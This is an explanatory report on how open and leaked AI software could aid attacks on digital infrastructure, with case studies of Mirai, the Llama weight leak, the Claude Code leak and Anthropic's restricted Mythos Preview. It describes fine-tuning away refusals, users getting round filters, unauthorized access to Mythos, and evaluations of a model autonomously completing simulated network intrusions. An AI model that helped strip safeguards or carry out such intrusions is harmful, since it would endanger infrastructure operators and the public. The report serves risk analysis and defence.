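# Open and Leaked AI Software: The Risk of Its Use in Attacks on Digital Infrastructure

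## What open and leaked AI software is, and what stands between it and an attack

Open AI software is artificial-intelligence software that its developer has published for anyone to download. Leaked AI software has reached the public without the developer's consent, through theft or by mistake. In both cases, the developer can no longer monitor or control how other people use their copies. Most people who download such software use it harmlessly. But the strongest models can now write programs and find security flaws in existing ones, so a malicious group might use them to break into the computers that run banks, hospitals or waterworks.

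How much a release or leak would help such a group depends partly on which software became available, since different pieces do different jobs.

### Weights, harnesses and source code

The core of an AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model produces useful output, and the finished weights contain what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A person who downloads the weights avoids that expense. With powerful enough hardware, they can run the model without an account or monitoring, copy it, or train it further on examples they choose, which is called fine-tuning. A law firm might fine-tune a model to make it better at drafting contracts.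 Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, sometimes without the user intending it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this tends to overstate how much the developer has shared. Many developers withhold the training data and code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter little for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model.

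On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact another computer. An agent harness is the program around the model that lets it do these things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness describes the current situation to the model, checks the reply for a request to use a tool, runs the tool and feeds back the result. It repeats this until the task seems complete. It also selects which documents go into the model's limited working memory and keeps notes between sessions. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples. Both let a model search the web, run commands on a computer and edit many files at once.

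Someone who gets hold of a harness but no weights still needs a model to use with it. The harness mostly saves them engineering time, and that benefit may not last. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), harnesses lose value quickly because newer models can do on their own what older ones needed extra software to do. Developers also train their best models with a specific harness, which suggests that a leaked harness works best with the model trained with it. The finder may be able to reach that model only through the developer's own service.

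Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Harnesses, web browsers and computer viruses all consist of it. Someone who has a program's source code can see how the program works, build an altered version, or search the code for mistakes. Searching for mistakes is as useful to the program's maintainers as it is to an intruder.

### From internal use to published weights

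Developers can keep a model secret, give it away, or choose an option in between. The table shows the range that Bengio and colleagues describe, with their examples.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted service | Use the model through a website or app | Filter requests, watch for abuse, ban users, shut the service | Midjourney v7 |
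| Programming interface | Connect their own programs to the model | The same | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through the interface | Adjust the model without holding its weights | The same, though adjusted versions may refuse less | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Published weights | Download, run, alter and share the model | Publish newer versions and advice | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Published weights, data and code | Also study how the developer trained it | Publish newer versions and advice | BLOOM (BigScience) |

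The first four rows describe closed models. A developer can move a model down the table, and some do so deliberately in a staged release, which gives the model to selected users first and to the public later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a closed model can always be opened later but cannot then be closed again.

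A model's weights are files, and every copy works as well as the original. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users. But anyone who has already saved the file can still run it or upload it somewhere else, and the developer can't make people install a corrected version. Licence terms help only to a limited extent, because somebody has to enforce them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

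If a closed model's weights were stolen, they would be in much the same position as openly released weights. The situation could be worse, because the developer would have had no chance to prepare the model for release. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

### Dual use and digital infrastructure

A dual-use tool can be used for both helpful and harmful ends. Password-recovery software can open a spreadsheet for an owner who forgot the password or for a thief, and a program that lists the security flaws in a company's website produces the same list for the company and for an attacker. AI models that are good with code are strongly dual-use. This makes a simple ban on "dangerous" skills awkward, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

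Digital infrastructure is the equipment and services that other computer-based activity depends on. Paying for a coffee by phone may involve the shop's router, a mobile network, a card company's data centre and the bank's software. Some digital infrastructure is critical, meaning that its failure seriously harms society, as in energy, transport or public administration. In a waterworks, a programmable logic controller, which is a small industrial computer, opens valves and starts pumps. An attack that reaches this controller could affect the water, whereas an attack on the utility's billing system delays invoices.

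### Who might attack

AI developers often give vague descriptions of the attackers they worry about. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with little definition. One of the few precise descriptions came from the company Magic, which imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

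Zhang's alternative, which began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, rates a group separately on six attributes:

- skill with AI, from typing requests into an existing service, through running a model of one's own, to altering weights and inventing new methods
- prior knowledge of the field of attack
- organisation, from a handful of people to an institution of a hundred or more
- infrastructure, from public resources to large dedicated facilities
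- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from less than a day to more than six months

It helps to keep these separate because a real group can be strong in one and weak in another. One of Zhang's example profiles is a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million and at most a week to spend. They handle AI tools fairly well but know little about their target. (Zhang describes their AI skill as intermediate but puts them in the tier labeled "advanced".) A model would probably help this group most by filling gaps in their knowledge. Veteran intruders would have fewer gaps and might value speed instead.

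The six attributes do not include aim, which appears only in the profiles. This seems an important omission for attacks on infrastructure, because a group that wants a ransom will choose different victims from a group that wants a blackout, even if their six attributes match. Jaikaran (2025), in *Cybersecurity*, a report for the US Congress, notes that most cyber criminals want money. They have fewer resources than states and use novel techniques less often, yet their attacks are often highly effective. States mostly score high on the scales, but they may also direct criminal groups, so a gang's own budget can be a poor guide to what it can do.

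In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) chose scenarios that match attackers' skill with their aims. They rank skill on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the top operations of the most capable states. In their scenarios, hobbyists send fraudulent messages, and groups on the third step are ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. Sabotage of energy or water facilities begins at the fourth step. Murray and colleagues left out hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure because they judged that hobbyists are generally unable to do it. Much of the dispute over open AI software is about whether it changes that judgement.

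### Five barriers

An attacker's first obstacle is lack of skill. Running a model, directing it through a long task and understanding a target's systems are separate abilities, and few groups have all of them. A release can lower this barrier indirectly. Tse and colleagues point out that unskilled users do not need to alter a model themselves, because a professional team can remove its safeguards once and publish the result for everyone.

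Publication can, however, raise an attacker's computing costs. A customer of a hosted service pays for each request, while the owner of a downloaded copy must supply the hardware. The largest open-weight models require substantial hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the added misuse risk from them to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. Spending more on computing can also improve a model's results. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them do more computing on each.

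Two further barriers depend on the developer. The first is safeguards in the model, such as trained refusals. These remain in the weights when a model is published, but it is doubtful how well they survive deliberate tampering. The second is the provider's control of access. A company that runs its own model can check who its customers are, notice suspicious patterns of requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this for a published copy. Even on closed services, users sometimes get round the filters. A group shut out of the best closed model may also settle for an open one that is some months behind.

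The last of the five barriers is the target's own defences: repairing flawed software promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login, separating office computers from industrial equipment, and keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach. Publishing a model does not change these defences, and they are the only barrier that the potential victim controls.

### A simple model, and marginal risk

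The barriers act together, and a rough way to see how is to multiply:

*expected successful attacks a year = groups willing to attack × share able to run the software × share of those able to put it to use × chance of success*

Computing cost and control of access mostly affect the second term, skill and safeguards the third, and the target's defences the fourth.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 groups are willing to attack, 20% of them can run a newly released model, and half of those can put it to use. That leaves 100 groups. If each makes one attempt a year with a 2% chance of success, there would be an average of 2 successful attacks a year. If the attempts are independent, about one year in eight would have none.

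The release adds fewer than two attacks a year, because the 100 groups already had other tools. Its marginal risk is the number of attacks expected each year with the release minus the number expected without it. If the older tools gave each group a 1.5% chance of success a year, the groups would average 1.5 attacks a year without the release, and the release would add 0.5. The table shows this case and three variations, all with invented numbers.

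| Case | With the release | Without it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates of 2% and 1.5% | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Better defences halve both rates | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Better defences cut the rates to 1% and 0.5% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only 60 of the 100 groups could have used the older tools | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Better defences reduce the total in the second and third cases, but they reduce the margin only if they work about as well against the new software as against the old. In the last case, the new software is no more effective than before, but the margin more than doubles because the software brings in groups that had no usable tool.

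An estimate of the risk a release adds depends on what attackers are assumed to have without it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight developer Reflection, rates hacking risk as "limited" if a model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This is a reasonable test of one release, but it can miss risk that builds up over several, because each release joins the baseline for the next. If four successive releases each add 0.5 attacks a year, together they add 2, but no single comparison will show more than 0.5. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation.

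Murray and colleagues' method is the closest published one to the formula above, but it uses a different baseline, a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. The numbers come from past incidents, human experts and, for most scenarios, language models simulating experts. In seven of nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm. This result covers AI as a whole, so it does not show how much harm any one open-weight model adds, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

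Their treatment of success is still useful because it requires every step of an attack to work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has five steps, each with a 46% chance of working. The attack would then succeed about 2% of the time. Software that made one step certain to work would raise this to about 4.5%, and most attempts would still fail at one of the other four steps.

The simple formula leaves out damage, which may be its most serious gap. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, yet half an extra attack a year on small shops looks the same in the table as half an extra attack a year on power grids. The formula also treats its terms as fixed and separate, although groups copy one another, try again after failing, and look for substitutes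 when a developer withholds a model.

It also has no term for defenders who use the same software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes them. When a developer keeps an AI model closed, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute. In Commey's illustrative settings, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders take 1.43. After one year, roughly 61% of the attackers would have an equivalent, compared with 50% of the defenders. Immediate publication would therefore have given more new capability to defenders than to attackers, provided the software is equally useful to both.

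Opportunists, however, lack the means to look for substitutes, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit at once. Commey finds that the harm from their misuse can outweigh what defenders gain. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some set of assumptions.

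## Three leaks: Mirai in 2016, Llama in 2023 and Claude Code in 2026

After a leak, the developer can no longer choose among these policies, and the consequences depend heavily on the kind of software. Mirai was a finished attack program whose source code became public in 2016. Llama was a general language model whose weights leaked from a research-only release in 2023. Claude Code is an agent harness whose source code Anthropic published by mistake in 2026. Nobody managed to recall the copies in any of these cases. Attackers were disrupting major internet services with Mirai's code within three weeks, while Llama and Claude Code needed much more work before they could do comparable harm.

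### Mirai: a finished attack program

Mirai hijacked internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It tried default passwords, which many owners never change, and installed itself wherever one worked. The hijacked devices formed a botnet, a group of machines that one operator controls without their owners' knowledge. The operator used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which the devices all send traffic to a target at once until real users can no longer get through.

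Three young men in the United States, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, created the Mirai botnet in the summer and autumn of 2016, according to the US Justice Department, which announced their guilty pleas in December 2017. Their motives seem to have been commercial. Poireault (2026) writes in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* that they built Mirai to attack Minecraft servers and to sell protection against such attacks.

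The most thorough measurements come from Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses that ordinary traffic has no reason to reach. Every infected device searched for new victims more or less at random, so some of its probes reached these addresses, and a quirk in Mirai's code made those probes easy to recognise. Because a device's address can change from day to day, the team counted only the devices that were searching at the start of each hour, to avoid counting the same one several times.

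| Time | Infected devices | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2016 | 11,000 after ten minutes, 64,500 after twenty hours | Mirai starts to spread |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 | Record attack on a security blog; source code published on the 30th |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 | A variant begins to exploit a flaw in home routers |
| Late February 2017 | About 100,000 | Some network operators have probably cleaned up their customers' devices |

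The Mirai botnet did serious damage before its code became public. On 21 September 2016 it hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. Attackers had targeted the site 269 times in about four years, and this attack was 35 times larger than the average.

Nine days later, Jha posted the source code on Hackforums, an English-language forum for hackers. People usually call this a leak, although the author released the code himself. Writing as "Anna-senpai", he said that he had made his money and that too many people were now watching. He added that internet providers were cleaning up infected devices, so the most he could gather had fallen from 380,000 to about 300,000. Krebs suggested a less generous reason on his site, KrebsOnSecurity (2016). Malware authors often publish their code when investigators get close, so that they are not the only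 people with a copy. Krebs also predicted that many new botnets would soon flood the internet with attacks.

On 19 October Black Lotus Labs (2016), the research team of the network company Level 3, reported that the release of Mirai's code had inspired a significant number of new attackers. Two days later, a Mirai botnet overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped translate website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. According to WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’*, prosecutors did not believe that Mirai's three creators were responsible for the attack, because Jha had already posted the code.

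Antonakakis and colleagues traced the attack to a set of control servers, the machines that send a botnet its orders, which shared nothing with those of the original Mirai botnet. The malware showed no sign of development over time, so its operator had apparently used the code much as Jha published it. Even so, the new botnet seems to have grown about as large as the original. At one large US internet provider, infected devices looked up its control servers 61,440 times on the busiest day, compared with 58,335 for the original. These counts are a rough guide to size because they cover only one provider's customers.

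Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming companies rather than Dyn, and that the disruption to everyone else was a side effect. Many of the commands also named servers of Sony's PlayStation network, which relied on Dyn, and the same botnet was attacking other gaming companies that day. If they are right, knowing the attacker's aim would have been little help in predicting the damage.

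Other operators changed the code more. One botnet attacked Lonestar Cell, a telephone company in Liberia, 616 times between October 2016 and February 2017. Press reports disagreed about whether this slowed the whole country's internet, and the study could not settle the question. In late November 2016, a variant that broke into home routers in a new way caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in Germany. Changing the code did not guarantee success. One operator kept adding passwords to try, but ranked only 19th of the 33 groups of control servers in the study.

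Over five months, the researchers recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, including a Russian cooking blog, an Italian politician's website and two sites run by Chinese dissidents. This mix suggests that some operators were selling attacks to customers. Operators also attacked one another, targeting 47 of the 484 control servers that issued commands.

The release's contribution to this is harder to measure. Colon's *Mirai Malware Infections Skyrocket Following Source Code Release* reported that Level 3's count of infected devices rose from 213,000 before the release to 493,000 soon after it, though Level 3 warned that it could see only part of the botnets' infrastructure. Antonakakis and colleagues, who counted differently, linked the biggest jump to the router flaw that one variant began to exploit two months after the release. Mirai also deleted rival malware from the devices it entered,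 including other versions of itself, so new operators were partly dividing up the same cameras and routers. Would-be attackers also had another option in Bashlight, a similar program that already controlled nearly a million devices by Level 3's estimate.

The release probably increased the number of people who could run a large botnet more than it increased the number of devices available to them. In the formula from the previous section, it raised the share of willing groups able to run the software and put it to use. By December 2016, Jha and Norman had moved on to a different botnet, which made money from fake clicks on advertisements, but attacks with Mirai continued without them.

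### A decade of reuse

Mirai's descendants are still active. In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports more than three million hijacked devices and attacks as large as about 30 terabits per second, nearly fifty times the size of the attack on Krebs. The operators rented out access to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from their victims.

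The Hacker News (2026) describes all four as Mirai variants, but the 2016 code does not explain all of their success. KimWolf and JackSkid allegedly infected devices that a firewall normally shields from the internet, which the original Mirai was not designed to do. There are also many more connected devices to hijack than ten years ago.

Yi Ping (Cara) Lin, a researcher at the security company Fortinet, found another descendant of Mirai, a botnet that had been attacking devices since July 2026, and named it Evooo1Bot. Poireault reports that it still uses Mirai's DDoS component, but its developers have added encrypted communications and ways to exploit a range of known flaws, including one from 2007 and one in a Mitsubishi Electric unit for monitoring and controlling remote equipment. Lin thinks the most important addition is a module that lets an attacker route traffic through a victim's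 device to hide its source and to reach other computers on the victim's network. Published attack code can thus remain useful as a component long after the complete program is outdated.

### Llama: weights from a research release

Meta announced its language model Llama on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. CyberScoop reported that Meta offered it under a non-commercial licence to researchers approved case by case. Those researchers received the weights themselves, so access would stay restricted only if every recipient kept the files private.

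Meta's restriction of Llama to selected researchers lasted about a week. On 3 March 2023, somebody posted a link to the model's files on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The files were shared as a torrent, which means that people who downloaded them also passed pieces to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Somebody also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page asking the company to add the link there. Meta said it would continue to share the model with selected researchers.

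Opinions differed on how much harm would follow. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", in a message quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords or money. The Register (2023) was more sceptical, because Llama was awkward to set up for anyone who did not already work with such systems, and turning it to harmful ends would take further expertise. The Register also claimed that the model needed hundreds of thousands of gigabytes of storage, which must be a mistake. At two bytes per weight, the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. However, running a model of that size quickly took far better hardware than most people owned.

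Three months after the leak, in a U.S. Senate (2023) letter of 6 June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal warned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the model might be used for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before the release, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. Their main complaint, as Hawley's office summarised it in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), was that Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal and that within days the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

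The objection was as much to the way Meta had released Llama as to the leak. VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the objection as a threat to open-source AI in general, at a time when Congress was beginning to consider AI regulation. Zuckerberg declined to comment, and Meta restated its commitment to open science.

It is hard to tell how much misuse the leak caused, because people can rarely tell which model wrote a fraudulent email. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, and it did the same with later versions. After that, evidence that a group had misused "Llama" no longer meant that it had used the leaked files. The allegations of Chinese military use that Özcan and colleagues cite, for instance, concern Meta's models generally. To estimate the leak's marginal risk, researchers would have to isolate the harm that people did with the original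 Llama and could not have done with another model, and Llama 2 was available less than five months after the leak.

### Claude Code: a harness without its model

The Claude Code leak began with a packaging mistake. Programmers install and update Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages. Before publishing a program there, a company usually compresses the source code into a form that computers can run but people find hard to read. The tool that does this can also produce a source map, a file that links the compressed code back to the original so that the company's engineers can trace errors. Source maps for closed software are supposed to stay inside the company.

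Trend Micro, a security company, explains that Anthropic's build tool created source maps by default and that they were not on the list of files to leave out of the package. Anthropic therefore released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its source map, a file of 59.8 megabytes according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the map file and announced it on the social network X, where the post drew millions of views. Accounts differ on how the file exposed the source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says the file pointed to an archive of the code on Anthropic's own cloud storage, whereas DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* says Shou used it to decode the package. Either way, the public could read more than 512,000 lines of code in about 1,900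 files.

Copies spread within hours. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people saved the complete code in several repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Other users then made linked copies, which GitHub calls forks. Anthropic quickly withdrew the faulty version, but by then there were more than 40,000 forks, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company told reporters that the cause was "human error, not a security breach" and that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

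The Claude Code leak did not include the weights of any Claude model. Anyone who wanted to use Claude with a leaked copy still had to send each request to Anthropic's service, where the company had the same controls over them as over users of the official program.

The leak revealed less new information about the harness than its size suggests. Outside developers had already worked out parts of Claude Code from the compressed version, and Axios notes that its source material had leaked once before, a little over a year earlier. Most of what was new concerned Anthropic's plans. The code contained dozens of switches for features that the company had apparently built but not released, such as an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away, and a way for Claude to review one session and apply the lessons in later ones. Axios expected competitors to benefit most, from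 what it called "a free engineering education".

The harm that security companies documented had little to do with the contents of the code. Trend Micro reported that criminals disguised malware as Claude Code to get people to download it. Criminals who do this rely on a famous name and the public's eagerness to see the files, and they do not have to understand the real program. A lookalike package, with a name similar enough that a hurried programmer installs it by mistake, exploits the same kind of interest. The victims are mostly curious developers, but these schemes can still endanger infrastructure if a developer's computer holds passwords for an employer's systems.

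To turn Claude Code into a tool for breaking into companies, a group would have to understand and alter a very large program, then connect it to a model. Anthropic might notice if that model were Claude. With an open-weight model, nobody would be monitoring its use, but the harness would probably work less well. The group could also have started from a harness that other developers had already published on purpose, so the leak probably adds only a small risk of this kind. Readable source code also makes it easier to look for flaws in Claude Code itself, which could affect the many programmers who use the official version.

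Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that this was Anthropic's second accident within days. The company had also left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Mythos. Neither accident required an intruder, which shows that companies prepared for spies and thieves can still lose software through an incomplete list of files.

### What takedown notices can and cannot contain

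Meta and Anthropic both tried to contain the spread with takedown notices. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, lets copyright owners notify a website that a user has posted their work without permission. Websites that promptly remove the material are protected from lawsuits over it, so they have good reason to do so before hearing any objections.

Anthropic's DMCA notice took down far too many repositories. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that the notice focused on one repository and nearly 100 of its forks, but GitHub applied it to a network of about 8,100 repositories. TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026) reports that these included legitimate forks of code Anthropic had published. The company said this was an accident and reduced its demand to the one repository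 and 96 forks, a little over 1% of the repositories originally affected.

Something similar had happened with Llama in March 2023, when GitHub acted against a network of 403 repositories after a notice from Meta (2023). GitHub explained that the network had more than 100 members and that Meta had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed its copyright to the same extent as the original. Once thousands of people have copied something, the owner can list the copies one by one, which is slow, or ask the host to remove the whole network of forks, which may affect people who did nothing wrong.

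Neither approach reaches copies that people have already saved or are sharing by torrent. Ars Technica judged that Anthropic still faced "an extreme uphill battle" in limiting the spread of its code. A takedown notice does discourage companies from building products on leaked software, since they could be sued. But criminals are already breaking more serious laws, so a copyright claim is unlikely to worry them.

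Mirai's creators could not easily file a copyright complaint, and the code stayed in circulation. The botnets still shrank, because other people dealt with the infected devices. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 38,589, or 98.5%, between September 2016 and February 2017, and they suspected some network operators had taken action. Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers through automatic updates, and infections fell soon afterwards.

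Many other devices had no such update system. KrebsOnSecurity explained that restarting a camera wiped Mirai from its memory, but the camera could be reinfected within minutes if the owner did not change the password. On some models the owner could not change it because the manufacturer had built it permanently into the device. More recently, police have gone after the operators. In the March 2026 operation, US investigators seized internet domains and servers that the four botnets relied on. Such seizures can cut off millions of devices from their controllers without investigators having to find each device.

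These measures suit a botnet, which has to communicate with its operator and leaves traces on other people's networks. They would do little against a leaked model, which a group can run without contacting anyone. Claude Code falls between the two, because Anthropic can act against a leaked copy as long as its user wants to work with Claude.

### Why only Mirai was ready for use

The table compares the barriers that remained for an attacker with a copy of each piece of software at the time it became public.

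| Barrier | Mirai | Llama | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Setting up control servers | Running a model and planning an attack around its output | Altering a large program and carrying out the attack |
| Computing | Mostly the victims' own devices | The attacker's own or rented hardware | Little for the harness, much more for a model |
| Developer's control | None | None over the copies | Anthropic's service, if the copy uses Claude |
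| Target's defences | Often just a factory password on the hijacked devices | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Mirai's developers had already solved the problems that would have stopped most imitators. Their code found vulnerable devices, took them over, kept them under control and directed them at a target. Operators could improve the code, but the Dyn attack suggests that they did not have to. The hijacked cameras also supplied the botnet's computing power, each contributing a little.

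The type of attack also made reuse easy. Flooding a bank's website with traffic takes much the same steps as flooding a cooking blog, so an operator could switch victims by changing an address. Breaking into a particular bank, or tampering with the pumps at a waterworks, requires knowledge of that organisation's systems, which no program from 2016 could supply in advance. Mirai was therefore dangerous to services that must be reachable over the internet, but much less so to equipment that an attacker would have to break into and understand.

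Llama supplied a general ability but no plan for an attack. In 2023 it could have helped a group write phishing messages, but the group would still have had to find addresses, set up a fake website, collect the stolen passwords and turn them into money. Skilled fraudsters could already do all this and might have saved time on the writing, while beginners would have been stuck on the other steps. Claude Code can connect many steps, but it needs a capable model to select them.

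However, the difference between a general model and a finished attack program depends on how many of the steps the model can work out and carry out by itself. A model that could find a flaw in an unfamiliar system, write the exploit and use it would leave much less for the attacker to do. Anyone who obtained its weights would be in a position more like that of Mirai's imitators than that of the people who downloaded Llama. The draft announcement that Anthropic exposed a few days before the Claude Code leak was about a model with, in Nolan's summary, "unprecedented cybersecurity risks".

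## Claude Mythos Preview: keeping a model capable of hacking to selected users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to organisations it had chosen, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a model with similar hacking ability. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards meant to block hacking. Anthropic has never published the weights.

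### Why Anthropic held the model back

To break into a system through a software flaw, an attacker has to find a flaw that weakens security, called a vulnerability, and then write an exploit, a working means of taking advantage of it. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes this as a direct result of the model's general skill at understanding and changing complicated programs. If so, other developers' models will probably reach similar ability as they improve at coding.

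*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, provided some of the first outside evidence of the model's hacking ability. The institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated company had no staff defending its network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

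It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, though it got stuck among the ordinary office computers and never reached the machinery. The version Anthropic gave its partners later completed that simulation in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence.

Anthropic kept such a model from the public because it could not yet prevent misuse. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, the company wrote that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent it.

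### Who got access, and what they found

Anthropic calls the restricted programme Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The list price was high, at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

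In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project. Many were in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

Anthropic reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within about a month. Outsiders cannot check most of them yet, because software companies usually keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days while they write a fix and users install it. Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read.

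| Serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, fixed | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, so false alarms were fairly rare. The model's sense of severity was less reliable, since the checkers agreed that a flaw was serious only 62% of the time. (The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked.)

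The low number of fixes is the more worrying result. Anthropic expected the number to rise, because many reports were recent and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. But it also admitted that it was adding to the work of maintainers who were already overloaded. Serious bugs took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, which counted flaws of every severity, put the share of reported flaws with a confirmed fix at about 6%.

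Companies fixed their own code faster than volunteers fixed open-source software. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. Open-source volunteers have to read each report, confirm that it is correct and find time to act on it, so part of their delay has little to do with which model finds the flaws.

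*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online chat gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an outside contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model using information from an earlier breach at another company. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

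David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, thought something like this was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have gained access, but his only evidence was how easily the chat group had done so. The group could only use the model. Anthropic still held the weights and could shut the intruders out once it had identified them.

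### How large the jump was

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called Anthropic's publicity "fear-based marketing". In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) made a similar argument, although one of its unnamed sources said Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which lowers the skill required. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users said they still needed capable people to direct the model and check its results.

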